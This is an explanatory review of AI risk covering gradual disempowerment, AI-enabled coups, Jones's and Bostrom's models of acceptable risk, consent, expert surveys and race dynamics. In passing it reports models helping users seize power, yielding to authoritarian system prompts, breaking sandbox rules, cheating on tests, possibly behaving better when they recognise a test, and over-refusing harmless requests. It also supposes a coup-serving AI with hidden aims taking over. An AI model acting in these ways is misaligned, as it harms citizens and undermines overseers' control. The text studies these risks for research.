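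*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to states that depend on oil revenue, whose governments need little of their citizens' labour and so have less incentive to look after them. The paper recommends taxing the use of AI early, before governments lose the incentive to share the proceeds. But it overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that a government can pay for its citizens' comfort while giving them little say in how they are governed.

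Norway shows that oil money does not always weaken democracy. It had strong courts, parties and unions before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the revenue. This suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. However, AI could weaken citizens' position in ways that oil did not, because oil never replaced Norway's teachers, police or soldiers, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

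### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission does very little harm by itself.

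Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids. A healthy society could cope with any one of these. But a government will struggle to organize people during a blackout if nobody believes it, and to repair the grid if it has lost much of its tax revenue.

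A coup fits the decisive pattern, although people rather than an AI would be in charge afterwards. Gradual disempowerment is accumulative, but unlike Kasirzadeh's example, it doesn't require a collapse.

| Route | What happens | Who intends it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders | The group that takes over | A few people rule and nobody can remove them |
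| Accumulating damage | Fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses weaken institutions | No one intends the whole | A shock brings society down |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments, companies and media stop depending on people | No one | Society keeps running, but people no longer shape it |

These routes can also combine. A country that had already replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI to save money would be much easier to seize. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought writes that she wishes researchers better understood the relative importance of power grabs and gradual disempowerment.

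### Whether people could keep control, or regain it

People who doubt these scenarios can point out that AI companies have owners, that governments face elections and that courts can stop both. If voters saw their influence slipping while they still had the power to enforce new laws, they could tax AI, give every citizen shares in it or require a person to make certain decisions.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how elections could continue but matter less and less. Candidates compete to offer the best material benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads. No one cancels an election or breaks an obvious rule, so there is no clear moment for a court to step in.

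In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts treat people as onlookers. They describe many ways a problem can make itself worse but hardly any ways it can provoke people to stop it. Workers have resisted before. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Countries will also respond differently, and the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may soften the shock there. Jedlička therefore considers a worldwide, permanent loss of human influence less likely than a future that branches into different outcomes.

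This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, but it is less reassuring about how the conflict would end. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and the Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance will probably work best before AI can replace the people who resist. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could set off serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

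Even a large loss of influence would not be an existential catastrophe if people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Suppose an AI has decided all of a country's disability claims for 20 years. A new government could order human officials to take over again, but it might find that nobody remembered how to assess a claim. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organizations check in advance whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep enough expertise to do it. The benefits office could, for example, have people handle every claim for one week a year.

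*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions are aligned with people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If governments already ignore many of their citizens, those citizens have less influence to lose, but society may also be worse at correcting its course than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

AI could also give citizens more influence. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can use a model to contest an eviction, and a local newspaper can search thousands of pages of government contracts for signs of corruption. Amodei's proposal for equal access to AI in disputes with the government would extend these benefits. But a better argument helps the tenant only if the court still has to consider it, and the newspaper depends on a model that the developer could change or withdraw.

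### Early measurements

Some researchers have started to look for these effects in how people use AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and seem to have sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

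The severe forms each appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, though the mix of people sending feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, so a company that trained its models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

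These are harms to individuals, and letting AI write a love letter does not take away a person's political rights. But Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people on those teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, important work could stop reflecting human values even though humans still officially do it.

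*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested seizing power more directly, by asking 24 models to help users gain power or take it from others. The models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. The refusal rate was 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society, so the models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests aimed at a society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% for the most compliant model to 35% for the strictest.

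Not every answer should count as a failure, because the requests didn't say how the user meant to take power, and some of the ambitions are ordinary, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds. The models also refused 20.3% of control requests that shifted no power, so a high refusal rate may partly reflect general caution. But the models varied widely, and a plotter can choose the most compliant one. The models were more reluctant to help when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which might slightly slow the transfer of power to AI.

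*AuAu* (2026), a test of whether models favour authoritarian ideas, found substantial authoritarian tendencies in every model it covered, whether the developer was American, European, Russian or Chinese. Adding a simple authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions from whoever operates the model) made these tendencies much stronger, and only two of 17 models resisted. The result suggests that a ruler could make many existing models more authoritarian without retraining them, although expressing authoritarian views is very different from helping to arrest members of a parliament.

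Influence across a whole society is harder to measure. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, collects figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and government. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes combining several measures of who holds power over AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that many such proposals do not separate uses of AI that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a doctor who checks a diagnosis with AI and a hospital that lets AI overrule its doctors would both count as adoption.

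Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking who can settle a decision. Suppose a loan needs approval from three of five reviewers. If AI replaces one reviewer, at least two people still have to agree to every loan. If it replaces two, at least one person does. If it replaces three, the bank can approve a loan without any person agreeing. A table of AI adoption would count all three replacements the same way, so it wouldn't show that the third one removed people's power to block a loan.

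### Obedience and central control

Alignment would reduce the risk of AI rebelling, but obedient AI would also be useful to someone planning a coup. The online post *Extreme power concentration* argues that even if researchers solved alignment, AI could make states less accountable to citizens, and more stable, than any earlier dictatorship. Alignment would not stop gradual disempowerment either. For example, people could lose their say over lending even if every bank's AI followed its manager's instructions perfectly.

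A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons and government systems, and could not easily use other people to supervise it. If the AI had its own aims, it would have an excellent opportunity to act on them. Research on hidden goals is therefore useful against both coups and AI takeovers.

Developers could train AI to refuse some orders, as a conscientious soldier would, but someone has to decide which ones. If the president decides, the refusals offer no protection from the president. If a company decides, an unelected executive can overrule an elected government. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War a "warning shot" for risks of this kind. A legislature could write the limits in public and let courts interpret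 them, though both are slow compared with AI.

The same problem affects plans to make AI safer by putting fewer people in charge of it. If a government merged the leading developers into one national project, they would no longer race one another, and a single set of weights would be easier to protect from theft. But whoever ran the project would have exclusive access to the best AI, which is one of the conditions that make a coup easier. Keeping several developers reduces the danger of a coup but makes a race more likely. Publishing the weights would spread power furthest but make misuse easier.

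A regulator doesn't need to have all of these powers. Inspectors could be allowed to shut down a data centre without being able to run the models inside it, and courts could review their decisions. Several countries could share control of an international body. The ban that MIRI's researchers propose includes some protections like these.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people can later remove such safeguards and that badly executed plans could backfire. A president who wanted sole control of AI could replace the regulator's staff and then use its authority to close only rival projects. An inspectorate that can stop a dangerous training run is useful against an AI that might escape. But before creating such an inspectorate, a legislature should ask what the worst plausible future president could do with it.

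## How much risk the benefits are worth

Two people can agree about every danger of advanced AI and still disagree about whether to go ahead with it, because one of them would accept a larger risk for cures and wealth. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each tried to calculate how much risk would be reasonable. The highest risk they find acceptable ranges from under 2% to 97%, depending mostly on what they assume about the benefits.

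### Wealth against a risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year of using it also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He asks how long people should use it before they stop and live on what they have gained.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI brings a 1% chance of losing that value, an expected loss of about 6% of a year's consumption. It also raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth having at first. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to additional consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

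How long people should keep accepting the risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, which economists call logarithmic utility. The value of life would then rise slowly, and people should keep going until they are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, so at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they would be accepting about a 33% chance of extinction in total.

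Suppose the AI is as productive and as dangerous as before, but each doubling of wealth improves life only half as much as the previous one. There is then a limit to how good life can get, and with Jones's numbers even unlimited wealth would make an average American's life only about a sixth better than it is today. In this case, people should stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%.

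If the yearly risk were 2%, even the first year would not be worth the risk on either assumption, because people would lose 12% of a year's consumption on average to gain 10%. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". The model is therefore much more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for setting policy.

Jones also models the danger as a single gamble at launch and works out the highest risk worth taking.

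| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, going from fast growth to unlimited wealth hardly changes the limit, but halving the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises it enormously. A fifth car is worth less to its owner than the first, but the value of an extra century of life doesn't fall in the same way. Someone who mainly expects AI to make goods cheaper should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

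Jones acknowledges two large omissions. His models don't allow for delay or spending on safety, either of which might lower the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would think extinction far worse, as Parfit did.

### What a lower risk is worth in money

Jones's second paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. US government agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year,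 so Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified. In the United States, that is well over $1 trillion a year.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP while trying to avoid it, although he doubts this was the ideal amount. His calculation counts only people alive today, so readers can find it persuasive without caring about distant generations.

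However, $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only a little of it. Jones's main example assumes that half the risk can be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that. This would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person, much less than the cost of about $85,000 a person.

Yet Jones's January 2025 draft gives the best budget in this example as 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That comes to about $134,000 a person, more than removing the entire risk would be worth. The draft seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which would understate the cost of safety about tenfold. The 5% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit.

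Cheaper measures could still easily be worth the money. If spending 1% of GDP for ten years cut the risk from 1% to 0.8%, each person would pay $8,500 for a reduction worth $20,000. But even in Jones's simulations, which covered a wide range of assumptions, the best budget was zero about a third of the time, mostly when the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it.

### Forty years against 1,400

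Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, measures the benefits in years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI medicine kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, average life expectancy with a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

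The limit depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If AI extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the highest risk that still raised life expectancy would be 33%. If it added just two years, perhaps by curing a few common cancers, the limit would be under 5%.

In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom warned that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the calculation covers only life expectancy. People rarely judge gambles by life expectancy alone, and he pointed out that few would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The calculation also allows only two choices, launching now or never launching, although people might be able to wait until a launch was safer.

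### How long to wait

Bostrom adds waiting to the model by comparing two yearly rates. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch, and so of missing its benefits. Meanwhile, safety research reduces the chance that the launch will kill everyone. Let

- m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40
- m₁ be the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400
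- p₀ be the risk of launching today
- r be the rate at which that risk falls.

After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), and a person's life expectancy is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is the number of years a person can expect to live while waiting. The rest is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest where the slope of E(t) is zero. Differentiating and cancelling the common factors leaves

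p₀e^(−rt) × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁

so people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Solving for the time gives

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. People should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. That takes 9.4 years, the same figure as in Bostrom's table.

The waiting stops when the risk reaches 18.6% because each further year raises the chance of success by less. The first year cuts the risk from 50% to 45%, which raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, and easily makes up for the 2.5% of people who die. When the risk is 18.6%, another year lowers it only to 16.8%. The chance of success then rises from 81.4% to 83.2%, an improvement of about 2.3%, which is too small to make up for the 2.5% who die.

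| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the launch thresholds follow from his formula. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, his table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model noticed this misprint.

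In the top row, where safety research makes very slow progress, launching is the better choice in the model even at a 69% risk of killing everyone. The model counts only the remaining years of people alive today. They will die anyway if nobody launches, and most would die before waiting did much good. A pessimist about safety research might conclude from the same facts that nobody should launch at all.

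In Bostrom's model, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. It shortens to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if people also value each additional year of life a little less than the one before. These changes are small, but when a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, caring 3% less about each successive year turns an immediate launch into a 29-year wait. The slower the safety progress, the more the answer depends on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute.

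The basic model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, and it assumes that safety improves at a steady rate and that everyone gets the treatment. It treats the launch date as something people can simply choose, though a badly designed pause could make things worse.

### Unequal shares of the risk

A launch has one date for everybody, but the best date differs from person to person. With the same 50% risk falling by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. If the older person chose the date, the younger one would face a 48% risk of dying at launch, instead of 13% on the date they would have chosen.

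The acceptable risk also depends on wealth. Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they might accept a larger risk to get it. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much to well-being as the last, his formula implies that an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7% in return for 10% growth. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much.

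These figures assume that the poor person actually gets the extra 10%. If the growth went mostly to the owners of AI companies, the poor would run the same risk of extinction for much less. Commenters on Bostrom's paper raised the same problem with medicine. Suppose only one person in ten could afford the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so the launch would raise the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years, so no risk would be worth taking for them.

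Governments could change this by guaranteeing access before a launch. Without such a guarantee, most people can learn very little from an average about whether the gamble is good for them.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's model takes the person-affecting view. He had planned to repeat the analysis on the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never be born, but left this for future work, which he says "might never get done".

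His earlier writing suggests that the result would be very different. In 2013 he estimated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which is that fraction of his figure of 10¹⁶ possible future people. By this estimate, delaying AI for a year would be worthwhile if the delay lowered the risk by that amount, even if AI could have prevented all of the roughly 62 million deaths that year.

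Nobody could measure such a small change in risk. The impersonal view can therefore justify almost any delay that seems to help, but it could also justify haste if a delay slightly raised the chance of a war that ended humanity.

In Jones's models, too, giving more weight to the future can favour taking more risk. Suppose AI brought unlimited wealth but no longer lives, and each doubling of consumption added half as much to wellbeing as the last. Discounting the future less would lower the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halved the death rate, discounting less would raise the limit from 30% to 91%, because many later generations would enjoy the longer lives. That increase assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If people could wait and launch AI more safely, later generations would still get the longer lives.

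Most people probably care somewhat about future generations but don't count each possible person equally. The commenter who found the misprint tested a compromise in which people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The life expectancy of people alive today would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from nearly 19% to about 6%.

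Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that even an analysis limited to existing people should consider more than how long they live. Many also want their children to be happy and the world to continue after them. Bostrom answered that some of these wishes conflict, because people also want their parents to live longer. His answer addresses wishes about family, but not the wish for the world to continue. Bostrom agreed that this wish belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he did not attempt in his paper.

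Another critic in the discussion argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom said he was not claiming the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", where several moral views share influence over a decision.

### Surviving and having a good future

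The philosopher William MacAskill argues that survival alone does not secure a good future. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 95% chance of surviving, but under a dictatorship that achieves a tenth of the future's potential value. Another gives a 90% chance of surviving and achieves half of that potential. The second policy has almost five times the expected value (0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45, against 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095), even though humanity is less likely to survive under it.

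These numbers are only illustrative, but the point weakens any calculation that counts every outcome without extinction as a success. A launch that left a few people in permanent control of everyone else would pass Bostrom's test as long as the population lived for 1,400 years. One commenter on his paper thought lasting servitude was a typical result of AI that obeyed only the powerful. Others doubted it, because people with machines to do all the work would have no economic reason to keep servants.

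Uncertainty about how bad a failure would be can also favour speed. Bostrom's figures refer to the chance that AI kills everyone, and he thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would do so. If it spared some or all of the population, people concerned only with life expectancy could accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. People who care about freedom or self-government would want to know how the survivors would live.

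MacAskill's argument is a reason to use any delay for more than technical safety. A legislature could spend that time deciding who would control the AI and how citizens would share its benefits, since better alignment research would not settle those questions on its own.

### Whether people should have to consent

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the odds. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent". He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and would instead require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

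He also doubts that ordinary people would make the trade that Bostrom's model favours. If they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, though researchers could easily test it.

When Kulveit made a related objection, Bostrom replied that analysing a patient's options does not take the decision away from the patient. He expects the processes that decide the matter to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and wants to know how people could improve the outcome a little. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a company could still use the result to justify going ahead without asking anyone.

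A majority vote would not solve the whole problem. If 60% of the world's eight billion people voted for a launch, more than three billion would face a risk they had refused, while a 60% vote against it would deny the chance to dying people who wanted to take it. A patient whose surgeon declines to operate can look for another surgeon, but these people could not seek a launch elsewhere, because any launch would affect everyone. No institution today could hold a fair global vote, and governments that do not hold free elections could hardly consent on their citizens' behalf.

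Häggström's requirement is still useful for deciding who has to make the case. In medicine, the patient does not have to prove that an operation is too dangerous. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, developers would need to persuade the public that the risk was worth taking before going ahead.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Voters' consent to the risk would have to be informed, but nobody can give them a reliable estimate of the danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People in the industry use "p(doom)" as shorthand for their personal best guess at the odds, but they disagree about what counts as doom.

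| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, over two years later | Nearly the same question | Median between 40% and 60% |
| AI experts in May and June 2026, assuming slow progress to 2030 | Chance by 2100 that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% |
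| The same experts, assuming rapid progress to 2030 | The same outcome | Median 10% |
| 241 language models in 2026 | The question put to researchers in 2023 | Median 10% |

The 2023 survey is still a common reference, but its answers are three years old and predate most of the evidence about AI agents. The researchers' mean was more than three times their median because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those researchers with the Harvard audience, whose median estimate was about ten times as high. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, so their answers are a poor guide to what experts or the public think.

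*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the newest expert figures. They cover a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is much less severe than extinction, but they exclude cases where humanity permanently loses power and few people die. Experts thought such a catastrophe five times as likely by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and systems that solve famous mathematical problems have already begun to exceed that level. The rapid scenario is still well beyond today's AI, because it also requires machines that match the best humans at physical tasks.

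The public isn't always more pessimistic about AI than experts are. When the same survey asked about much smaller disasters, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%.

Individual estimates differ far more than survey medians. Grey and Segerie list 46% for Paul Christiano, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that many such figures come without a date and refer to different outcomes. Someone who says 5% by 2050 and someone who says 20% eventually might not disagree.

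Language models agree with one another much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the middle 90% of their 241 estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the estimates are not independent. The models learned from many of the same texts, including human estimates of this risk.

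### Which inputs matter most, and which could be measured

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about whether to launch. Suppose we treat 5%, the researchers' median in 2023, as the chance that a launch kills everyone. If AI brings 10% growth, and each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model is 4.9%, so the launch is slightly too dangerous. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29% and the launch is easily worthwhile. Under Bostrom's rule, people should launch at once if safety improves by 10% a year, but wait about seven months if it improves by 50%. On the impersonal view, they should wait as long as delay makes humanity's survival more likely.

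Nearly all of these calculations favour developing AI quickly if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and hardly any do if it is 99%. Between those extremes, the answer depends largely on whether AI will greatly extend life, how quickly the risk would fall and how much future people count.

Researchers can gather evidence on the first of these by counting how many AI-designed drugs pass clinical trials, and later checking whether death rates fall in places that adopt AI medicine early. If AI mostly produced slightly better versions of existing drugs, 1,400 years would be a very poor assumption. Trials of treatments for ageing would take many years, but they would be especially informative because they bear directly on the largest number in Bostrom's model.

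How fast the risk falls is harder to measure. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, rule-breaking fell from 39% to 3.1% of scenarios in five months. If the risk of extinction fell that fast from 50%, the wait under Bostrom's rule would be less than ten months. But breaking out of a sandbox is very different from causing human extinction, and the newer model may have behaved better because it recognized the test. Having teams search for deliberately hidden goals would provide better evidence. Giving some teams several times the budget of others would also show whether money makes AI safer, which Jones had to assume.

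Surveys could replace some of the guesses about what people want. Researchers could ask old and young people in rich and poor countries what risk of death they would accept for 20 more years of healthy life, or for 1,000. They could then repeat the question with everyone's children also at risk. The answers would be evidence for or against Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even small risks.

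Forecasters can build a track record on short-term predictions about AI, though never on human extinction. In mid-2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good prediction record) both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Scoring many such predictions would identify the people who best understand AI's near future. They might still be wrong about 2100, because a good record on regulations and cybercrime is only weak evidence that someone can predict an event that has never happened.

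Surveys and experiments cannot determine how much weight to give people who may never be born, or whether a majority may risk the lives of people who refused. A government that sets a limit on risk has to answer both questions, even if only implicitly.

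## Whether development goes wrong by default

For now, companies and armies mostly decide how much AI risk everyone else faces. If ordinary incentives already make them careful enough, special efforts to steer AI are mostly unnecessary. People who favour steering think these incentives work fairly well for everyday faults but badly for catastrophes.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

Suppose a company can earn $10 billion by launching a new model, and its customers would gain another $5 billion. The model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills two million people. At $10 million a life, those deaths would be a loss of $20 trillion, so the expected loss from launching is $20 billion, which is more than the $15 billion that the company and its customers would gain.

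If the company is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, however many people die. Its expected loss is therefore $1 billion, so to the company the launch seems to bring a net gain of $9 billion. The other $19 billion of expected loss is an externality, because it falls on people outside the company.

Now suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and would halve the risk. It would save the world $10 billion on average but the company only $500 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not pay for it. That remains true even if customers gained $30 billion from the model and the launch was clearly worthwhile. The argument therefore shows that companies have too little reason to make AI safe, not that they build too much of it.

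Most of this gap disappears for smaller failures. If the model could do at most $1 billion of damage, and courts reliably made the company pay for it, the company would have good reason to prevent it. A company's good record on ordinary faults is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a rare catastrophe.

Executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, which should make them more careful than this calculation suggests. But competition can make people take risks that could kill them.

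### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

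A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model has no externality, since a disaster is just as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, so all the danger comes from the race.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team took every precaution, it would score 0.5. The weaker team could then win by setting its safety just below 0.6, and it would rather take that gamble than let its rival succeed. The stronger team can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, the size of its lead. It then scores 1.1, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions and guaranteeing a disaster. So the stronger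 team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

If enmity were 0.5, the stronger team could raise its safety to 0.8. The weaker team could still win by lowering its safety to just under 0.4, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting its rival win would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The result changes if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. These effects balance when

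s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e × n)

again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the overall chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

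Adding three teams raises the risk in every row, and so does greater enmity. The teams are safest when they know least. Two equally ignorant teams each have an even chance of winning without cutting corners, so each has a lot to lose by cutting them. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will give up safety to stay ahead.

Having more teams occasionally reduces the danger. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

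Nobody can measure enmity between real companies or countries, so these percentages are not forecasts. Still, Amodei's 2024 remark that AI in the hands of authoritarian states was "too terrible to contemplate" seems to imply an e close to 1. The model leaves out customers, courts and agreements, and has the race end with one winner. So far, several companies have kept releasing models of similar ability, and none has won permanently. Being first may therefore be worth less than it is in the model, unless AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a permanent one.

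The finding about information matters because companies have begun to publish more about their progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI had released its own record a month earlier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, seeing how close a rival is can make a leader less careful. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the figures to help companies agree on shared limits, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for agreements.

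### Customers, insurers, courts and reputation

People who doubt that development goes wrong by default point out that carelessness also costs money. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. A bank will not keep an AI agent that invents payments. In Gray Swan's tests, three of the most capable models had the lowest cheating rates. These incentives are real and probably explain much of the improvement in how models behave.

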